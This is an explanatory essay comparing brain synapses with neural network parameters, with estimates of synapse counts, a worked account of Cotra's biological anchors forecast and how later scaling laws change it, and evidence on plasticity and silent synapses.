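# Treating brain synapses as equivalent to neural network parameters

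## Synapses, parameters and three meanings of "equivalent"

A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell affects another. A parameter is a number in an artificial neural network that training adjusts. People who compare brains with AI systems often count one synapse as one parameter, so that the human brain corresponds to a network with 10^14 to 10^15 parameters (a hundred trillion to a thousand trillion). The largest networks today have roughly 10^12. Forecasters have used the comparison to guess how large a model must be to match human abilities, how much computing its training would take, and when someone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, for example, puts the size at about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Such forecasts would change substantially if a synapse corresponds to a hundred parameters, or to a hundredth of one.

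### What a synapse does and what a weight does

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends them. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) sets out the standard account of how a signal passes between neurons. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. At the far end, the spike lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, which opens channels there and slightly raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. If enough increases arrive close together, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

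The synaptic strength, also called the synaptic weight, is the expected size of that shift. The actual size varies because release is partly random. At a single release site, the probability that a spike releases anything can be below 0.1 or above 0.9. Strengths also change with the activity of the two neurons, a change called plasticity.

An artificial neuron is much simpler. It multiplies each input number x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results: y = sum of w_i x_i. Usually it then applies a fixed function to y, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and sends the result to the next layer. Most of a network's parameters are weights of this kind.

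If three inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 have weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1, the output is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the right answer was 0.8, raising the third weight from 0.1 to 0.15 would produce it, because the third product would rise from 0.2 to 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.3. Training makes corrections of this sort, but it moves all the weights slightly at each step, over a great many examples.

Real neurons doing the same job send all-or-nothing spikes, so an input of 2.0 has to become a firing rate. If three neurons fire 10, 5 and 20 spikes in a second, through synapses of strength 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1 in some unit of voltage, the total push on the receiving neuron is 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, ten times the artificial neuron's 0.7. The receiving neuron reaches its total through 35 additions, one per spike, while the artificial neuron uses three multiplications and a sum.

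The example is slightly simplified, because a real neuron does not keep a running total for a whole second. Each shift in voltage soon fades, so the timing of spikes matters as well as their number. Lecture slides by Guerzhoy at the University of Toronto put the comparison under the heading "Only an Analogy", partly because synapses are more complicated than a single weight. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to equate a synapse's random chemical release with one multiplication, and adds that modern AI is built on equating the two.

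### How many synapses a human brain has

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in the brain by counting them in small samples of tissue and scaling up. Nobody has counted them all, because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, which makes them visible only under an electron microscope, and they begin to decay shortly after death.

AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, gives one of the more careful estimates of the brain's total synapses in *Scale of the Human Brain*. Sampling studies of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, give about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. AI Impacts found no convincing synapse densities for the rest of the brain, so it guessed the neocortex's share of all synapses from its share of the brain's volume, about 80%, and of its energy use, about 44%. The whole brain would have about 1.3 times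 as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are proportional to volume, or 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use, which gives a total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

That range is narrower than the evidence supports, because it treats the neocortical figure as known. Textbook totals for the cortex, which AI Impacts also lists, run from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10^14 synapses. Applying the same two multipliers gives 0.8 to 5.5 × 10^14 for the whole brain. The lowest cortical total is paired with a count of 10 billion neurons and the highest with 20 billion. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* now puts the count at 12 to 16 billion. Multiplying this newer count by 7,000 synapses per neuron would lower the total, but that would be a mistake if the 7,000 came from dividing a measured number of synapses by an older neuron count.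 Fewer neurons would then mean more synapses per neuron, with the same total.

Forecasters more often use the wider range of 10^14 to 10^15. Carlsmith adopts it, citing a standard textbook that multiplies about 10^11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The upper end looks less well supported than the lower. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a few synapses each (a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000), so an average from the neocortex can't be applied to all neurons. AI Impacts found what looks like this mistake in a Wikipedia figure of 7 × 10^14, which came from multiplying the neocortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron by all 100 billion neurons in the brain.

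A per-neuron figure that includes both the connections a cell makes and those it receives also counts each synapse twice, because every synapse joins two neurons. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) therefore halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, which would give 5 × 10^14 synapses for 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each. The paper reports published counts of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, so the halved totals range from 1.5 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15. Some of that spread is real variation within the tissue. In one set of samples the paper cites, the average per neuron was about 16,000 in one layer of the cortex and 56,500 in part of another.

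Samples from other species can mislead as well. In a 2021 study described in the UChicago News article *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses*, Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues reconstructed 107 macaque and 81 mouse neurons from the primary visual cortex. The macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons. When the team trained artificial networks under a simulated energy budget, the larger networks became more sparsely connected, which suggests that primates may have fewer synapses per neuron because synapses take a lot of energy to build and run. Scaling up from mouse tissue would therefore overestimate the number of synapses in this region of the primate brain, but it might underestimate the number elsewhere. The review *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that synapse density in mouse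 neurons is higher than in the macaque's visual cortex but lower than in part of its prefrontal cortex. A density measured in one area of a primate's cortex therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

The best working figure for an adult seems to be a few times 10^14 synapses, though it could plausibly be off by a factor of three in either direction. Small children may have closer to 10^15. AI Impacts quotes an estimate of that size for three-year-olds, falling to between 1 and 5 × 10^14 in adulthood. However, it took the numbers from Wikipedia and could not read most of the paper behind them.

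### The one-to-one comparison in use

In a February 2024 interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared language models with a house cat. A cat has about 800 million neurons. LeCun multiplied this by 2,000 synapses per neuron to get 1.6 × 10^12 synapses, and equated that total with the number of parameters in a large language model. The largest models were then about that size, if GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, as rumoured. Yet a cat understands the physical world and plans complex actions better than those models did, and LeCun concluded that "we are missing something conceptually big".

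Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had used the same one-to-one comparison in 2023 to argue nearly the opposite. He told CBS News that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He concluded that they must have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

Both arguments depend on a synapse being worth about one parameter. If a synapse were worth a hundred parameters, the cat brain in LeCun's argument would match a network of 1.6 × 10^14 parameters, and the models might have fallen short of it only because they were a hundred times too small. If a synapse were worth a hundredth of a parameter, the human brain in Hinton's argument would match a network of a trillion parameters, the same size as the chatbot. It would then be harder to attribute the chatbot's advantage to a better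 way of learning, especially as it was trained on far more text than any person has read.

Language Log objected that a synapse, together with the cells it connects, is far more complicated than a single parameter, but conceded that nobody knows how much the complexity matters. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a guess in *Physical Foundation Models*. They start from 10^14 synapses, note that real neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, and suggest that human-level intelligence may need 10^15 parameters, "or perhaps even" 10^18 or 10^21. Those totals amount to 10, 10,000 and 10 million parameters per synapse, but the paper does not derive any of them from measurements of neurons. Mordecki (2026) still compares synapses and parameters one to one in *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, which sets 10^14 to 10^15 synapses beside 10^11 to 10^12 parameters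 and warns that such comparisons are crude.

### What "equivalent" can mean

Carlsmith has a useful analogy. Suppose the only bridge over a river is made of steel, and someone asks how many bricks it is equivalent to. Bridges can be built of brick, but the question has no answer until the asker explains what the number is for. Someone asking the same question about synapses and parameters might want to know at least three things.

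One meaning of "equivalent" is that a synapse does the same arithmetic as a weight. This matters for estimating computation, the number of operations a machine must perform to run a model. Carlsmith's simplest estimate counts one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, for each spike that reaches a synapse, to add the synaptic strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, this gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. Sarpeshkar's estimate, which Carlsmith also discusses, counts at least 40 FLOP per spike just to track how the spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. By that estimate, a synapse takes much more computation to imitate than a weight does.

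"Equivalent" can also mean that a synapse is one learned variable, a quantity that experience can set independently of the others. This meaning matters for estimating how much training data is needed. In the three-input example, each training case supplies one equation, so three suitably different cases are needed to determine three unknown weights. If the first two weights must be equal, two cases are enough. Large networks do not follow such a simple rule, but Carlsmith points to research linking the size of a model to the amount of data it needs, and the total computation for training depends on both the computation per example and the number of examples.

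Synapses and parameters can also be compared by how much information they store. A synapse that can take n distinguishable and equally likely strengths holds log2(n) bits, so two strengths give one bit and 32 give five. Engineers commonly store a weight in 8 or 16 bits, while the estimates for synapses that Carlsmith collects run from a quarter of a bit to about five. The memory needed also depends on what is being recorded. Nowinski calculates that a basic map of the brain's wiring needs 14 bytes per synapse to record which two neurons meet and at which of their terminals, not counting the synapse's strength. An ordinary artificial layer doesn't need these addresses, because a weight's place in the table already shows what it connects.

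In an ordinary neural network layer, each weight fills all these roles. It requires one multiplication and one addition, training can set it separately, and it takes up a fixed number of bits, so the parameter count gives a fair idea of computation, data and memory. Synapses need not combine these roles in the same way. A synapse whose strength never changes still adds to the voltage whenever a spike arrives, so a simulation must compute its effect, but the synapse requires no training data. A synapse that experience can switch only between weak and strong is a full learned variable but stores only one bit.

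Artificial networks can also have different numbers of multiplications and learned weights. Image models often slide one small grid of weights across a whole picture. A 3 × 3 grid moved over an image of 100 × 100 points stops at 9,604 positions and performs 86,436 multiplications with only nine weights. A sheet of neurons doing this job would need a separate synapse for every multiplication. If genes set the same nine strengths at every position, the sheet would do the arithmetic of 86,436 weights but have no learned variables. If experience set each synapse separately, the sheet would have 86,436 learned variables, compared with nine in the artificial network.

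Most disputes about synapses concern only one of these meanings, and an argument that holds for computation may not apply to the amount of training data needed. The following sections give each answer in parameters per synapse so that the answers can be compared. For a brain with 3 × 10^14 synapses, ten parameters per synapse implies a model with 3 × 10^15 parameters, and 0.01 parameters per synapse implies one with 3 × 10^12.

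## How the biological anchors report reaches 3 x 10^14 parameters

Cotra's figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters is so close to the number of synapses in an adult brain that it looks like a synapse count under another name. She reached it by a longer route. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation the brain does, raised the estimate somewhat, and worked out how many parameters a neural network doing that much computation would have. (TAI stands for transformative AI.)

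The biological anchors report estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It estimates the cost of training from six comparisons with biology, called anchors. The lifetime and evolution anchors count the computation done in one human life and in all of animal evolution, so they need no parameter count. The genome anchor bases its parameter count on the size of the human genome. The three neural network anchors all use 3 × 10^14 parameters and differ only in how much experience they assume a model needs before one can tell whether it is doing well. The research group Epoch AI puts the combined weight of these three in the report's forecast at 65%.

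### How much computation the model does

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computation largely from Carlsmith's study. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of that study, Carlsmith (2020) explains that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would probably cover the signals that neurons send each other and the changes involved in learning. Two calculations give this range. The first multiplies the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that reach synapses each second by the 1 to 100 FLOP it might take to imitate the effect of each. The second multiplies the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons by the 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s it might take to imitate the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

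Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. A separate method, which scales up estimates for the retina by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 to cover the whole brain, gave less consistent answers. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, leads to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. Deep networks that predict the firing of retinal cells lead to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated the higher figures as only weak evidence that the main range is too low, because those networks may do far more arithmetic than predicting the cells' firing requires.

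Cotra's central estimate for the brain was also 10^15 FLOP/s. For a transformative model she raised it tenfold, to 10^16, to allow for how sophisticated 2020 network designs seemed compared with brains. This was a judgement, though she had some evidence from other technologies. Paul Christiano, one of the project's advisers, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tended to use about 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

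The 10^16 figure is in FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 4,000 words a second goes through about a thousand subjective seconds every real second. The unit allows a fair comparison between a brain and a model running at a different speed.

### From computation to parameters

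A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a simple network, each parameter requires 2 FLOP per pass. Other designs use each parameter several times in a pass, and Cotra put the typical range at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. Image models can go much higher. For example, each weight in the previous section's 3 × 3 grid is used in 9,604 multiplications per pass. However, Cotra thought image models were a poor guide to what a transformative model would look like.

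The report then assumes that a model running at human speed would make 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. Multiplying this range by 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second would then have between 10^13 (10^16 / 1,000) and 10^17 (10^16 / 0.1) parameters.

The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10^15. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a popular account of the forecast, gives this figure and simplifies the step to 10 FLOP per parameter. Cotra chose a lower number because she expected researchers to get more computation out of each parameter where they could, since a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. For simplicity, she divided the FLOP estimate by 10^1.5, or about 30, which gave 3 × 10^14.

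That central figure is a little hard to reconcile with ordinary language models. If each parameter performs 2 FLOP per pass, reaching 30 FLOP per second takes about 15 passes per second, which is above her range of 0.1 to 10. At three passes per second, which is closer to human reading speed, the same 10^16 FLOP would imply about 1.7 × 10^15 parameters. Her central figure fits a network that uses each parameter more heavily, for example 10 FLOP per pass at three passes per second.

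Cotra described the ratio as a rough regularity with known exceptions. One is Google's GShard, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters in any one pass. Such a model could have far more parameters than would be expected from its computation.

### How the synapse count gets in

Synapses appear openly at just one point in this derivation. Cotra gave three reasons for assuming 0.1 to 10 passes per second:

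- Each synapse in the brain receives a spike roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. If parameters are broadly like synapses, a model should use each parameter about that often.
- People speak about 2.5 words per second, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1. A language model that handles one word-sized piece of text per pass would need a few passes per second to keep up.
- Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, or nearer 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players. If each pass produces one action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes per second.

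Only the argument from spikes compares parameters with synapses. Without it, the other two arguments would still support a range of about 1 to 10 passes per second, and the smallest possible model would still have 10^13 parameters.

But the number of synapses also affects the result through the estimate of the brain's computation. The following calculation is not Cotra's own. It combines her steps with Carlsmith's. Suppose the brain has N synapses, each receives r spikes per second, and each spike takes c FLOP to imitate. Then

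brain FLOP/s = N r c

and Cotra's model performs ten times as many, 10 N r c. The model's total is also the number of parameters P, times the FLOP each parameter performs in a pass, k, times the number of passes per second, f:

P k f = 10 N r c

If the model uses each parameter as often as a spike reaches a synapse, then f = r. The firing rate cancels, leaving

P = 10 N c / k

With N = 3 × 10^14 synapses, r = 0.3 spikes per second and c = 10 FLOP per spike, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central estimate. If k is 100, P is 3 × 10^14, or one parameter per synapse. If k is 2, as in a simple network, P is 1.5 × 10^16, or 50 parameters per synapse. Raising the number of passes from 0.3 to 3 per second reduces that to 5 parameters per synapse.

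The estimate of 3 × 10^14 parameters is close to the synapse count partly because the synapse count was one of Cotra's inputs, and doubling it would double the estimate. If she had reached the same number without counting synapses, the match would be some evidence that a synapse is worth about one parameter. The match was not guaranteed, though, because Carlsmith also drew on neuron counts and on the retina, and the ranges for k and f are wide enough that the result could have differed from N by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

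Another problem is that c measures the arithmetic needed to imitate a spike's effect, which need not be related to how many variables experience can set. Using Sarpeshkar's figure of 40 FLOP per spike instead of 1 multiplies P by 40 without adding any learned variables to the synapse. Models of complex dendrites, which need even more FLOP per spike, would raise P in the same way. Cotra's method converts an estimate of computation into a number of learned variables, which is safe only if the ratio of computation to learned variables is similar in brains and neural networks.

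### What the parameter count costs in training

For the neural network and genome anchors, Cotra calculated the cost of training from a single formula:

Train FLOP = F × H × K P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 10^16 |
| H | effective horizon, in subjective seconds per data point | 32 seconds, 8.8 hours or 1 year |
| P | number of parameters | 3 × 10^14 |
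| α | how steeply the need for data rises with P | 0.8 |
| K | constant that sets the overall amount of data | about 40 |

The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it may be about a second, since each word tests the prediction. For learning complex new things over months or years, a skill evolution selected for, it could be as long as a human generation. Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her three neural network anchors divide the possibilities into short horizons (1 to 1,000 seconds), medium horizons (up to a million seconds, or about 12 days) and long horizons (up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years).

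K P^α is the number of data points, each lasting one horizon. Learning theory suggested that the data should grow in proportion to the parameters (α = 1), but experiments gave different estimates. The language-model results available in 2020 gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and a study of a range of supervised learning problems gave 1.39. Cotra chose a central value of 0.8, with a wide margin. She also assumed that a network with 10^12 parameters needs about 10^11.2 data points, or 160 billion. Dividing this by (10^12)^0.8 = 10^9.6 gives K = 10^1.6, or about 40.

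With the short horizon, the calculation runs as follows:

- (3 × 10^14)^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 40 gives 1.5 × 10^13 data points.
- At 32 seconds each, they last about 4.9 × 10^14 subjective seconds, or some 15 million years of experience.
- At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

Cotra's median for short horizons was about 10^31 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten gives her result as H × 10^30 FLOP, which would be 3 × 10^31 here, about six times the worked figure. The difference probably arises because Cotra multiplied probability distributions, and the median of the product can differ from the product of the medians.

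The formula also shows how an error in the parameter count affects training compute. If P rises tenfold while F stays the same, the model needs 10^α times as much data, which with α = 0.8 means about 6.3 times as much training compute. If F also rises tenfold, each data point takes ten times as much computation, so training compute grows by a factor of 10^(1+α), or about 63. Cotra noted this double effect and put it at roughly a hundredfold.

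The multiplier depends on why P changed. In P = 10 N c / k, more synapses or more FLOP per spike would raise the brain's computation, so F would rise too. A lower k would spread the same computation over more parameters, leaving F unchanged. The estimated training compute would therefore rise much more if the brain had ten times as many synapses as anatomists thought than if future networks used each parameter a tenth as much.

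### What later scaling results changed

Two years after Cotra's draft, DeepMind researchers published evidence that models need more data than she had assumed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examines how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. The researchers did more than 400 training runs, using models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

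If the best number of parameters grows as computation to the power a, and the best number of tokens as computation to the power b, then tokens grow as P^(b/a), so α is b/a. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a was 0.73 and b was 0.27, which makes α 0.37. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate a, with results between 0.46 and 0.50, which put α between 1.0 and 1.17. They concluded that doubling the parameters means doubling the text, and that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21.2 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter.

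To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Kaplan's team seems to have reached a different answer partly because it used small models and didn't count the parameters that convert words into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that allowing for these two choices removes much of the difference.

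How much this raises Cotra's estimate of training computation depends on whether K changes along with α. In a LessWrong discussion, *Link training compute optimal large language models*, one commenter changed only the exponent and calculated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need (10^5)^0.2 = 10 times more computation than Cotra had estimated. But the new results also imply a much larger K. At 21.2 data points per parameter, the worked case needs 6.4 × 10^15 data points instead of 1.5 × 10^13, an increase of about 420 times, and training takes 2 × 10^33 FLOP. The steeper exponent accounts for only a factor of three in that increase. The remaining factor of about 130 arises because Cotra assumed too little data even for a trillion-parameter model.

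That calculation treats each token as a data point lasting 32 seconds, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured data requirements only for ordinary text prediction, where training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At that rate, training 3 × 10^14 parameters on 6.4 × 10^15 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP, almost exactly Cotra's original median for short horizons. The Hoffmann finding therefore raises her estimate by a factor of hundreds only if the data requirement for text also applies to tasks with slower feedback.

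Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that Chinchilla oddly makes capable AI look further away in Cotra's framework. It let developers get a better model for the same money, which should have brought capable AI closer. But Cotra fixed P by reference to the brain, so a finding that a model of a given size should train on more data can only make that model more expensive.

Later work mostly supports an α near 1 but agrees less on how many tokens each parameter needs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original analysis, notes that several other groups found parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, though better data lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as computation grows. This would halve K and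 leave α at 1.

The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and learns from rewards. This matters because the longer horizons in Cotra's forecast mostly concern such training. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested her assumptions on video games and on a toy task of recognising handwritten digits. The best model size grew as computation to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, which corresponds to an α between 1.5 and 0.25. The paper warns against taking these fitted values literally and suggests that the power might be 0.5 everywhere if measured carefully enough. The amount of training varied much more, with a model of a given size needing about 2,000 times as much on the game Dota 2 as on the digits.

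The digit task also directly tested the role of H, the horizon length. The number of samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Cotra's formula has only the proportional part, so it should work when the horizon is long enough to make the fixed amount negligible. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* does not establish whether any realistic task has a horizon that long.

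*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) again found a power law linking the best model size to computation, and could predict performance reliably up to two orders of magnitude ahead. Cotra extrapolated much further. The largest training run she knew of, DeepMind's game-playing AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below her short-horizon median.

### The genome anchor

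Cotra's genome anchor uses the same formula and the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but far fewer parameters. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take four values, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra assumed one parameter per byte. For a brain with 3 × 10^14 synapses, that is 2.5 parameters per million synapses.

The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and that AI researchers might be able to do something similar. If the genome corresponds to the parameters, then synapse strengths correspond to values the trained system changes itself as it learns, and they add nothing to the parameter count P.

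Cotra paired the small parameter count with a long horizon, between 1 and 32 years, because evolution took about a generation to test each genome. With her central K and α, 7.5 × 10^8 parameters need about 5 × 10^8 data points. With a horizon of five years per data point, training takes about 8 × 10^32 FLOP. Her own median was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, well above the figure for the short-horizon neural network, which has 400,000 times as many parameters. At equal horizons, though, the smaller parameter count reduces training compute by a factor of 400,000^0.8, or about 30,000.

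Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build such a model. It would have to perform about 13 million FLOP per second for each parameter, compared with at most 1,000 in the networks she took as typical. Designing it might require researchers to understand how the genome builds a brain. She also argued that if so few parameters were enough, developers would already have used this approach to save money.

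Cotra found some evidence in mice, whose genome is about the same size as the human one. A mouse-like model might run on 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. If it had 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and needed one hour-long data point for each, training it would take 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which Cotra priced at $2.25 million. Developers could easily afford that in 2020, and several had tried and failed to build models that learn a complex new game within minutes of play.

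She thought it more plausible that the size of the genome limits how much of the training needs a long horizon. Evolution can't have stored more lessons from whole lifetimes than the genome can hold, so a model may need only about that many years-long data points and can learn the rest from quick feedback. That model could be an ordinary neural network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, in which case the size of the genome would not affect how many parameters a synapse is worth.

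## Which synapses are learned, and how many variables each one holds

Cotra's formula uses the parameter count P to estimate how much data a model needs, so a synapse should count toward P only if experience can change it. A synapse that can change may hold more than one quantity set by experience. Fixed synapses would therefore lower the exchange rate below one parameter per synapse, while synapses that hold several learned quantities would raise it.

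### How synapses change

Neuroscientists call a lasting increase in synaptic strength long-term potentiation and a lasting decrease long-term depression. Which of the two happens often depends on the order in which the two neurons fire. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, the synapse tends to strengthen. If it fires just after, the synapse tends to weaken. This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A common way of writing it takes Δt as the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike:

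Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how fast the effect shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows. With A₊ = 0.01 and τ₊ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds raises the strength by 0.006, while a gap of 60 milliseconds raises it by 0.0005.

A training step in an artificial network starts from an error instead. For one artificial neuron with output y and target t, gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by

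Δw_i = η (t − y) x_i

where η is the learning rate. In the earlier example with inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the output was 0.7 instead of the correct 0.8. With η = 0.1 the weights rise by 0.01, 0.005 and 0.02, and the output rises to about 0.75, which halves the error. If the right answer had been 0.6, all three changes would have had the opposite sign. Spike timing contains no such target, so a synapse whose sending neuron fired first would strengthen in both cases. Some models of the brain add a reward signal, such as dopamine, that scales the change at many synapses at once. That is still much less specific than a gradient, which gives every weight in a deep network its own share of the blame.

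Both rules use the activity of the particular neurons a connection joins, so both can set a million connections to a million different values. The lack of a specific error signal therefore affects how well the brain trains its synapses more than how many it can train.

A single neuron can also use more than one learning rule. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement (*Science*, 2025). On the apical dendrites, which reach towards the brain's surface, synapses strengthened if they had been active with their neighbours. On the basal dendrites, nearer the cell body, synapses strengthened if they had been active with the neuron's own spikes. Blocking those spikes reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones. Each rule applies to a whole region of the neuron, so it doesn't give each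 synapse an extra variable, just as using different learning rates in different layers doesn't add parameters to a network.

### Fixed and barely trained synapses

Genes cannot set each synapse separately, because the genome has only 6 × 10^9 bits, or one for every 50,000 synapses. Development must therefore set strengths by general rules or leave them to chance. General rules can still determine the strengths of many synapses, as in the earlier example of a sheet of neurons that repeats the same nine strengths at every position.

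The nematode *C. elegans* gives some idea of how much of the brain's wiring can be set by development. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues) cites a finding that 40% of the connectivity between neurons differed among worms with identical genomes, although most connections were the same. Chance during growth also makes individuals differ, and a connection that every worm has could still have a learned strength, so the 40% doesn't measure learning. Nobody has a comparable figure for people. Shapson-Coe and colleagues expect human circuits to be harder to match up, since people vary more in their genes and experience.

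Some people who doubt that each synapse should count as one parameter argue that many synapses can change but barely do. The brain has to rely on local learning rules, which makes it hard to train every synapse efficiently, and parts of the visual system may work largely with random connections that learning never improves much. Engineers can also build artificial networks with mostly random connections. In a network with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 units with random incoming weights, and 10 outputs, training only the weights into the outputs changes 100,000 weights and leaves 10 million fixed, so about 1% of the connections are learned.

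The usual reply is that the weights of a language model also start out random, and synapses presumably start no worse. A random start doesn't stop a connection from becoming useful, but the original worry was about how far training moves each connection afterwards. A better reply might be that a model's parameter count includes every weight that training is allowed to adjust, however little it moves. A fair comparison would then include all the synapses that experience can adjust, and only those.

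### Silent synapses

A synapse can exist without having any effect under normal conditions. Most fast excitatory signalling depends on AMPA receptors, which open when the neurotransmitter glutamate arrives. NMDA receptors also respond to glutamate, but magnesium blocks them until the receiving neuron's voltage rises. A synapse with NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors is therefore silent when the neuron is at rest.

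Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022), in *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex*, found that about a quarter of the synapses in the visual cortex of adult mice were silent, meaning they had NMDA receptors but no detectable AMPA receptors. Researchers had thought that silent synapses were common in young brains but rare in adult ones. The team physically expanded brain tissue from four mice to make small structures visible, and examined 2,234 protrusions on the dendrites of neurons. About 30% were filopodia, thin protrusions without the enlarged head of an ordinary dendritic spine, which was roughly ten times the share in earlier reports. The filopodia had the receptor pattern of silent synapses.

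The team then tested living slices of the same brain region by releasing glutamate beside single protrusions. All 21 spines produced a response in the cell body, while none of the 22 filopodia did. Filopodia did respond once the researchers removed magnesium, so their earlier lack of response was not due to the signal fading along a thin neck.

A quarter of the synapses therefore contributed nothing to the neuron's voltage at rest. That reduces the arithmetic a simulation needs, but not necessarily the number of learned variables, because a weight of zero is still a parameter if training can raise it. The weights of these synapses were easy to raise. Vardalaki and colleagues released glutamate at a filopodium, made the neuron fire 10 milliseconds later, and repeated the pairing 40 times in 20 seconds. Within minutes, the filopodia began to produce AMPA responses.

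The same treatment had no effect on the seven mature spines Vardalaki and colleagues tested, even when they raised the number of pairings to 90. They suggest that mature spines hold old information stably while filopodia take in new information quickly. If mature spines had stopped learning, only a quarter of the synapses in this tissue would still be learned variables. But testing one pairing procedure on seven spines in a slice can't establish that they have stopped, and other kinds of activity may well change mature spines. Even a spine that has become fixed may have acquired its strength through earlier learning, in which case it should count towards the size of the trained system.

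### Several synapses between the same two neurons

Two synapses from the same axon onto the same neuron may amount to one learned variable. If both carry the input x, with weights w₁ and w₂, and the neuron adds their effects, then w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x, and only the sum of the weights affects the neuron. This argument fails if the synapses sit on dendritic branches that process their inputs separately.

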